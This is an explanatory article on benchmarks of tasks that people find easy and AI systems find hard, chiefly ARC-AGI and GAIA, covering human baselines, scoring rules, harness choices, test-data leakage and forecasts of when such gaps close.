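# Benchmark Gaps on Tasks Easy for Humans as Measures of Progress Toward AGI

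## Background: tasks people find easy and machines find hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of human cognitive ability. There is no agreed way to measure how far off it is. One substitute is a benchmark made of tasks that ordinary people can do without training and that current AI systems fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. The benchmark gap is the difference between the human score, called the human baseline, and the best AI score. Researchers and commentators often treat this gap as the distance left to AGI, and some predict when AGI will arrive from how fast the gap shrinks.

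The best-known tests of this kind descend from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC task is a puzzle on coloured grids. The solver sees usually about three examples, each pairing an input grid with an output grid, and must infer the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one puzzle from Chollet (2019), the inputs show a red object and a blue object apart from each other, and in the outputs the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. A person can work out this rule from the examples and fill in the last grid. The next task has a different rule, so practice on this one is of little use.

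*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original benchmark's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its successor GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The gap between people and language models therefore stayed above 90 percentage points for four years. The gap was smaller for AI in general, because crude programs that enumerated candidate rules had scored up to 50% years before. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. *PotARCin* (September 2026), a study of how well models reuse the rules they infer, describes the original benchmark as close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score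 too near the maximum for the test to separate them.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what input the model receives, what it retains and which tools it can use. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 successor to ARC-AGI-1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Chollet and colleagues report that the same model scored 54% at $31 per task with a harness from the company Poetiq that made it refine its answers repeatedly.

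### Moravec's observation

The pattern behind these tests is older than ARC. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the classic description of it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers" but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

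*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how computers could do difficult reasoning before they could reliably do simple physical tasks. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and robot arms, and found that even their best software needed hours to locate a handful of blocks on a tabletop and lift them, when it succeeded at all. Carnegie Mellon later had two desk-sized machines that played grandmaster-level chess if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the actual pieces was complex and unreliable.

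His explanation was evolutionary. Animals that saw or moved badly were less likely to survive, and over hundreds of millions of years natural selection made large parts of the brain efficient at seeing and moving. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it poorly. People admire reasoning because it takes effort, but overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it. On this view, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

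Moravec also used the gap to predict when machines would catch up, an early example of the kind of forecast at issue here. Extrapolating from the circuitry of the retina, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion arithmetic operations per second. He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic but a million times less capable at perception and movement. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, closing a millionfold gap would take forty years, and Moravec expected adequate hardware in less than fifty. His timetable began with household robots that would clean bathrooms and cook meals, which he expected around 2000 to 2010. Computing power kept growing, but those robots did not appear on schedule, which suggests that they required more than faster arithmetic.

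The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, rate each for how hard it is for people and for AI, and look for a negative correlation. In his view, people instead pay attention mainly to tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Tasks like playing soccer, which are easy for people and hard for machines, make good research targets because human performance proves them possible. Tasks like searching the web, where machines excel, are profitable. Countless other tasks, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both, and programmers automate them without remark. Still others, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and few serious researchers spend time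 on them. Leaving out these last two groups makes the paradox appear to be true.

He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed worlds with fully specified rules and failed outside them, because open-ended reasoning draws on common sense. A machine may not be able to acquire abstract reasoning separately from the older abilities it depends on. The paradox has also already failed once as a predictor. Computer vision was one of its standard examples until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that were largely in place before *Mind Children* was published.

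This is a strong case against treating the paradox as a law about tasks in general, and against using it to predict which abilities will come late. It counts much less against the weaker claim that, at any given moment, some tasks are easy for people and beyond the best machines. ARC's designers needed only the weaker claim, since they deliberately looked for such tasks. But their choice affects what a gap means. Adversarial selection, the choice of test items because current AI systems fail them, produces a large gap on the day of publication whatever the general state of AI, so the size of that first gap partly reflects how well the designers searched.

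### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a reason to study tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. It separates intelligence from skill. A chess program is highly skilled at chess but cannot learn anything else. Its developers supplied that skill in advance, through built-in knowledge or training data, and with enough of either they can reach almost any level of performance on a task they know about beforehand. A high score on a known task therefore shows little about the system's own ability to generalize.

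Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty. Priors are the information the system has about a task before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it takin while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has already met. In his formula, difficulty is in the numerator and priors and experience are in the denominator, so if two systems reach the same skill, the one that did so with less prior information and experience is more intelligent.

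A fair comparison has to hold priors roughly equal, so ARC's puzzles contain no language and no facts about the world. They require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the notion of an object, simple topology and counting, which children typically have before age four. Solvers' experience of each puzzle is limited to a handful of worked examples. If the design succeeds, the remaining difference between solvers is how well they infer the rule from those examples.

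Chollet drew a criterion for AGI from the same way of thinking. On the day o3's high scores were announced, he wrote that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, gave the converse in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, saying that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot.

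By this criterion, a system that fails even one task people find easy is not AGI, though no single success is enough to establish that it is. Chollet applied the criterion to o3, which he praised as a breakthrough but declined to call AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In the same post, he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

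The criterion also doesn't specify how easy a task must be for people. When the foundation tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 66%, Kamradt said, and solving every task took the pooled answers of five to ten people. "Easy" therefore includes tasks that people get wrong about a third of the time on average. The criterion is also only loosely tied to the definition, since a system could pass it without being an efficient learner. The larger o3 run cost about $4,560 per task at ARC Prize's later estimate, against roughly $5 to pay a person, and OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. If spending on that scale removed the last human advantage, the system would count as AGI under the criterion, but someone who took the definition strictly could still disagree.

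### GAIA and the average assistant

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) based a very different test, *GAIA*, on the same conviction. They wrote 466 questions that a person might give an assistant. One of the simplest asks for the enrolment figure of a clinical trial on acne, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify the smaller figure, find the group of astronauts he trained with, work out which of them spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes. These steps don't require unusual intelligence. People need six minutes for the simplest questions and about seventeen for the most complex, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

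Human respondents answered 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered 15% correctly with plugins that let it use outside tools, and none of the hardest ones. Yet GPT-4 already did well on professional law exams. From this contrast, Mialon and colleagues hypothesized that the arrival of AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average human on questions like these. They posit this rather than derive it. The hypothesis is appealing because an assistant that can pass the bar exam but can't reliably look up a number is missing something basic.

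GAIA's evidence about the average human is weaker than the hypothesis needs. All the human testers held academic degrees, as The Decoder's *GPT-4 fails at simple tasks that humans can easily solve* pointed out, at a time when 37.7% of Americans over 25 had a bachelor's degree. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents on common benchmarks, the best entry for GAIA was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with 64.8% on the 165 public questions. Measured against the original human baseline, the gap had narrowed from 77 points to about 27 within two years.

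GAIA and ARC test for different weaknesses. A GAIA question requires English, web browsing, file handling and some knowledge of how institutions publish information, all of which developers can train into a model. In Chollet's terms, a GAIA score mostly measures skill, and a higher score could reflect either better learning or more training on the right material.

### Three meanings of AGI

How much any of these gaps matters depends on how AGI is defined, and people use the term with at least three meanings.

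*ARC-AGI Series* gives the ARC Prize Foundation's official definition of AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Under this definition, a gap with humans on unfamiliar puzzles bears closely on whether a system is AGI, and no amount of success on familiar tasks can make up for it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, and ARC-style puzzles test one of them, on-the-spot reasoning. Closing the ARC gap could therefore add at most a tenth of the total score, and a system with no lasting memory would fall short of the definition however well it did on ARC.

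The third meaning is economic and defines AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. Under this definition, a benchmark gap matters only if it keeps the system from doing a job that somebody pays for. ARC Prize calls this a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence, since developers can add the skills one by one. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow products such as the iPhone earn billions without being intelligent, so revenue is not a sign of generality. They also reject the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. The economic meaning is still attractive because governments and workers have to plan for lost jobs and automated industries.

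The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not another. A system that did most paid work after exhaustive training on each occupation, but needed thousands of examples to learn a new game, would be AGI in the economic sense but not by the foundation's definition. The economic definition also differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues on movement and handling, the gap Moravec described. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of AGI, while the economic definition requires it because the work of builders, nurses and cooks cannot be automated without it.

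### From a gap to a forecast

Forecasting a date for AGI from a benchmark gap takes four steps, and an error in any of them affects the forecast. One step is measuring the gap, which requires deciding whose scores make up the baseline and which harness the AI may use. On ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version released in 2026, the best AI score rose from under 1% in March to 99.9% in September under one of two test setups.

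Simple extrapolation from past scores can badly mispredict when the gap will close, as the original ARC shows. Language models gained five points on it between 2020 and 2024, and a straight line through those scores would have put them at the human baseline more than seventy years later, but the o3 result came within the year.

When a model closes a benchmark gap, its score alone does not show what skill it has acquired. *PotARCin* examines this problem for the original ARC, where a model may draw the correct output grid without having acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases.

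The last step is to estimate what remains, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls the residual gap, and how long it will take to close. The choice of definition matters most at this step, because a forecaster who uses the economic definition must allow time for robots that can clean bathrooms and cook dinner, while one who follows Hendrycks and colleagues can leave them out.

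## Measuring the gap: the human baseline and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games instead of static puzzles. The player, human or AI, sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo key and, in some games, clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The game moves only when the player does, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and the later ones combine what the player worked out earlier.

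In the game cd82, for instance, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both facts, then realize that the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. Another game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, lists four abilities the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning the moves to reach it. As before, the designers left out language, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

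The benchmark has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual competition.

### The human testers

To find out which games people could solve, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public play 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person tried about nine games, once each, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Chollet, posting as fchollet on the forum Hacker News, wrote that a large fraction of the testers were unemployed or under-employed, whereas many AI benchmarks use people with doctorates as their baseline.

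About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. According to Chollet, between two and eight people finished each game, usually five or more. The two-person minimum is a lenient definition of "easy for humans", because a game that only one person in five can finish would still have about a 62% chance of meeting it with ten players.

### How moves become a score

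ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency by comparing the number of moves a player needs with the number people needed, whereas earlier versions of ARC counted correct answers. ARC Prize calls the resulting score Relative Human Action Efficiency. Only moves that act on the game count, so an AI can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

The calculation begins with a single level. Let *h* be the human baseline for that level, in moves, and *a* the number of moves the AI used. The level score is

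$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The maximum for a level is 115%, according to ARC Prize's documentation. (The equation printed in the paper squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text agrees with the documentation.)

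The game score is an average of the level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Here is an invented five-level game in which the AI fails to finish the last level:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (capped) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
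| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 6.61, so the game score is 44%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels that the AI finished, which here is 10/15, or 66.7%. Very fast play on the early levels therefore cannot make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

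Squaring makes the scale harsh. An AI would score 25% if it finished every level of every game but used twice as many moves as the human baseline, whereas an ordinary count of solved games would give it 100%. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the rule penalizes trial and error and separates nearly human play from play that succeeds only eventually.

The very low scores of early 2026 reflect unfinished levels as well as squaring. In its official tests, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so any finished level earns at least 4%. A model that finished every level at that pace would score 4% overall, so models that scored half a percent must have left most levels unfinished. They may still have finished many tutorials. In a six-level game, the tutorial carries 1/21 of the weight, so a model that finishes only the tutorial earns 4.8% at human speed,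 but about 0.5% if it takes three times the human number of moves.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the gap at launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure follows from how ARC Prize chose the games and defined the score. ARC Prize had excluded every game that fewer than two testers finished, so at least two people had solved each remaining game. Anyone who matches the human baseline also scores 100%, because the formula divides by that baseline.

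Individual testers did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people attempted and finished each public game. In total, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The designers made the public games easier than the hidden ones, so the completion rate on the hidden games is probably lower.

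Unlike a completion rate, the official formula gives credit for partial progress. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI applied that formula to the published game logs and estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The average is below 100% because many testers never reached the later levels, which carry the most weight, and about half of those who finished a level were slower than the median on it.

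The baseline also leaves out players who gave up, because ARC Prize takes the median move count of only those who completed each level. In the game sp80, two of 12 players finished the last level, and the baseline there is the higher of their two move counts. To match the human baseline on late levels, an AI therefore has to use about as few moves as the best players.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, considers the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI close to p-hacking, the practice of choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. momom2 is right that the human 100% doesn't measure how well people do. But the gap at launch was real. The average tester scored 48%, some 47 points above models at half a percent. The choice of baseline began to matter only once AI scores reached the range of individual people's scores.

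The average tester scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, by Kamradt's figure, though every task had at least some human solvers. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post on why the average was so low, mentions that only two to five of nine people found the intended solution. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%. That is about 30 points above the average person and about four points below the pooled performance of many people, so whether a gap remains depends on the baseline.

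### The April change to the baseline

Three weeks after the launch, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best of about ten players to the median player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, when the maximum score for a level also rose from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very fast run partly reflected luck. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one.

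The effect on a single level can be large. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 22, 28, 30, 33, 35, 40, 48, 60 and 90 moves. The old baseline is 22 moves and the new one is 35, because ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even. An AI that needs 44 moves would score 25% under the old rule and 63% under the new one. ARC Prize put the net effect on actual scores at only half a percentage point. This is unsurprising for AI, since the models of the time finished few levels, but the new rule is much easier for a system that finishes most of them.

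Under the new cap, a score of 100% no longer means that the AI matched or beat the median human on every level, although ARC Prize says it does. In a five-level game, an AI could score 115% on each of the first four levels and 80% on the last, using about 12% more moves there than the median person, and still get a game score of 100%.

### Eight months of AI scores

ARC Prize has tested models with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, shows the model the state of the game and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and, when the conversation grows too long, summarizes the older parts, a process developers call compaction.

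The table gives scores on the semi-private games. Figures from before July come from ARC Prize's paper and posts, including *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Most later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The Standard scores of the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026*, an article by Faisal (2026) on the technology site Paktechstan.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
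|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | – |
| March–July | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | – |
| March–July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

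The results page doesn't show which harness produced each score. Fable 5.2's 97.72% must come from the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, and Faisal gives a different figure for Standard.

The ranking also depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness. At the end of 2026, the remaining gap to the 100% baseline is either zero or about 19 points.

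Each column uses a single harness, but many reports mixed the two. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and news coverage compared this with its predecessor's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own reporting had also mixed them. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

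Even within the Standard column, the prompt changed. At launch, ARC Prize told models only that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, it reworded the prompt to explicitly invite them to pass on useful context. The new wording may have helped later models somewhat, but it cannot account for the rise from 7.78% to 62.7%, which came after the change.

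### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

In the spring, ARC Prize staff had reviewed 160 replays and the models' reasoning to find the causes of the low scores, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never turned the observation into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 saw that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it, but never combined the two. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. Some passed a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next. GPT-5.5 in particular would state the right idea and then drop it for another guess.

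OpenAI's researchers saw similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol and found a cause in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

They changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it, and reran the public games. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six.

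Together with the two possible human baselines, this gives four sizes for the gap between people and a single model on the same 25 games:

| | Official harness (13.3%) | OpenAI's settings (38.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the 100% baseline | 86.7 points | 61.7 points |
| Against the average tester (48%) | 34.7 points | 9.7 points |

The experiment weakens part of ARC Prize's diagnosis. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 was unable to settle on a theory, but a model that keeps returning to its first guesses may instead have lost the reasoning that led to its theory. Lost reasoning is a less natural explanation for Opus 4.7's typical error, holding on to a wrong theory for too long.

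### Which harness is fair?

Before the dispute began, ARC Prize argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that the test should measure the AI model itself, not the ingenuity that engineers put into software for playing ARC games, because people solve the unfamiliar games at the testing centre without preparation. Results from specially built software of this kind, called harnesses, supported this position. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The engineers had evidently supplied a strategy that worked for some games and not for others.

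This is a strong argument against harnesses made for ARC, but it doesn't apply to the two settings that OpenAI changed, retained reasoning and compaction. Neither contains anything specific to ARC, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex. Both are also features of OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers use its models. The paper says that official scores should cover systems "served behind a general-purpose API" and predicts that the best ideas from harness research will end up behind such an API.

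In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that scores are comparable only if no company gets its own settings. According to The Decoder, the real disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If it did, the setup was not neutral in practice, even though ARC Prize applied the same policy to everyone.

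When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and committed to publishing both scores from then on. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it.

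Astra's results in ARC Prize's tests varied with the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it moves. The table rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
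| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW concluded that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, which is correct for Astra. But the harness doesn't account for the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games. Most of the increase from there to 99.9% on the hidden games came from a better model.

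The Provider Adapter is the closer match to how people were tested. A human tester remembered what she had been thinking one move earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. The Standard harness removes this memory from models that were trained to have it. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, and its notes can be inspected, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward is hidden from ARC Prize. The Standard harness also tests a real skill, recording what one will need later, and Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can be fairly good at it.

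More elaborate harnesses depart from the human conditions in the other direction, by giving the model tools that the human testers lacked. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For the maze game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict the patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, and the same caution applies to it.

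### What the scores cost

Action efficiency does not account for money or computation. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games.

People still cost less than Astra per game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game and $5 more for each one they finished. Since people finish about 42% of attempts on the public games, a finished game costs around $35, a tenth of Astra's cost. Most of that money pays for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

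A spending limit can also keep a score low. ARC Prize noted that the Opus 4.8 test exceeded its $10,000 limit, and announced a hard maximum per game. By September it was publishing Astra runs that cost up to $49,791. In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, which lowers the cost.

### Public games, hidden games and training data

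Scores on the public games are a poor guide to performance on the hidden ones. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set, with only the games changed. Developers can also study the public games as long as they like. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves. ARC Prize never includes public-set results on its official leaderboard. Its *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* explains that the separate community leaderboard uses public-set scores for ARC-AGI-3, which teams report themselves and the foundation checks only in exceptional cases.

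The Schema harness shows how far such a score can be from an unprepared player's first attempt. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% on the public games in the summer of 2026, when the best verified score on hidden games was 7.78%. They ran one model first, gave every game that scored below 80 to a second model, and kept the higher score. Human testers could not replay a game they had done badly on.

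Keeping the test games hidden does not fully protect a benchmark. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 represent colours as digits, and when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Both match ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data.

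This is good evidence that the model had learned the format in training, but no evidence that it had trained on the hidden answers. Public ARC tasks had been online for years, and developers were free to train on them. ARC Prize worries more about a method that doesn't require a leak. A company can have a model generate new ARC-style puzzles and solve them, check the solutions by computer, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, the model will have trained on something similar to each of them. ARC Prize believes this happened with both earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not, although the colour code alone doesn't establish it.

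ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attack in this way. It has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The designers also gave the hidden games largely different mechanics. But a company could still train on invented games of the same general kind, and outside testers would struggle to detect it. The semi-private games also reach a company's servers whenever ARC Prize tests one of its models, which creates a risk of leakage that the foundation considers small.

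The annual competition partly checks for leakage, because entries run offline on games from the fully private set. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a freely available Chinese model, a single graphics card and a limit of nine hours. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. High scores are therefore possible without any leak through a company's servers. Since the entrants built these systems for ARC, the scores don't measure how well a general model copes with unfamiliar games.

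### A checklist for reading a reported gap

- **Whose score is the human baseline?** Look for the average tester's score. If the source gives only "100%" or "solvable by humans", the number probably describes a group of people, and one person may score half as much.
- **What does the scale count?** Convert the score into tasks finished where possible. On a squared efficiency scale, 25% can mean that the AI solved everything slowly.
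- **Did the rules change between two scores?** Compare the dates of the scores with the benchmark's changelog, and look for changes to the baseline, the caps and the prompt.
- **Which harness did each AI use?** Don't subtract scores from different harnesses. When a source gives only one, look for the other before drawing a trend.
- **Did the people have the same help?** Compare memory, notes, tools and the number of attempts on both sides.
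- **Which tasks, and who ran the test?** Give most weight to hidden tasks run by the benchmark's owner, and least to public tasks that a developer ran and scored itself.
- **How many runs stand behind the number?** A headline may report the best of several settings. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six, though in that case the lowest was 96.7%.
- **What did it cost?** Check whether a spending limit cut the AI's run short, and whether the price per task is one that anybody would pay.
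- **Could the AI have practised?** Ask how closely the hidden tasks resemble public ones, and whether the developer has said what it trained on.

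## Forecasting when a gap will close

A forecast needs a target score as well as a record of past scores, because AI can match the average tester, reach 50% and saturate a benchmark years apart. Forecasters usually pick a target below 100%, since an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards 100% never reaches it. They can estimate when the best score will pass the target by extrapolating from how long earlier benchmarks lasted, scores on the benchmark itself, a measure of general ability, or the length of tasks that AI can complete.

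### Counting from the release date

The cheapest method ignores the scores altogether. It needs only a list of earlier benchmarks, with the years each one lasted from release to saturation. If *F(t)* is the share that saturated within *t* years, it serves as the estimated chance that a new benchmark will do the same. For a benchmark that has already lasted *s* years, the chance becomes

$$P(T \le t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}$$

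Suppose four of ten earlier benchmarks saturated within a year and eight within two. A new benchmark then has a 40% chance of saturating in its first year. If it survives that year, it has a 67% chance of saturating in the second.

The host of a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, that implies the gap would close between the summer of 2026 and the spring of 2028. The best score passed 99% in early September, so the range was right, but it was too wide to plan around.

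Benchmark lifetimes have also been getting shorter. The original ARC lasted five years before o3 scored 75.7%, while ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, had a score of 92.5% by July 2026. Averaging lifetimes over the whole period therefore tends to give dates that are too late. Leaving out benchmarks that nobody has saturated yet causes the opposite error, because only those that were saturated quickly remain. The unsaturated benchmarks belong in the calculation, with their current ages as minimum lifetimes.

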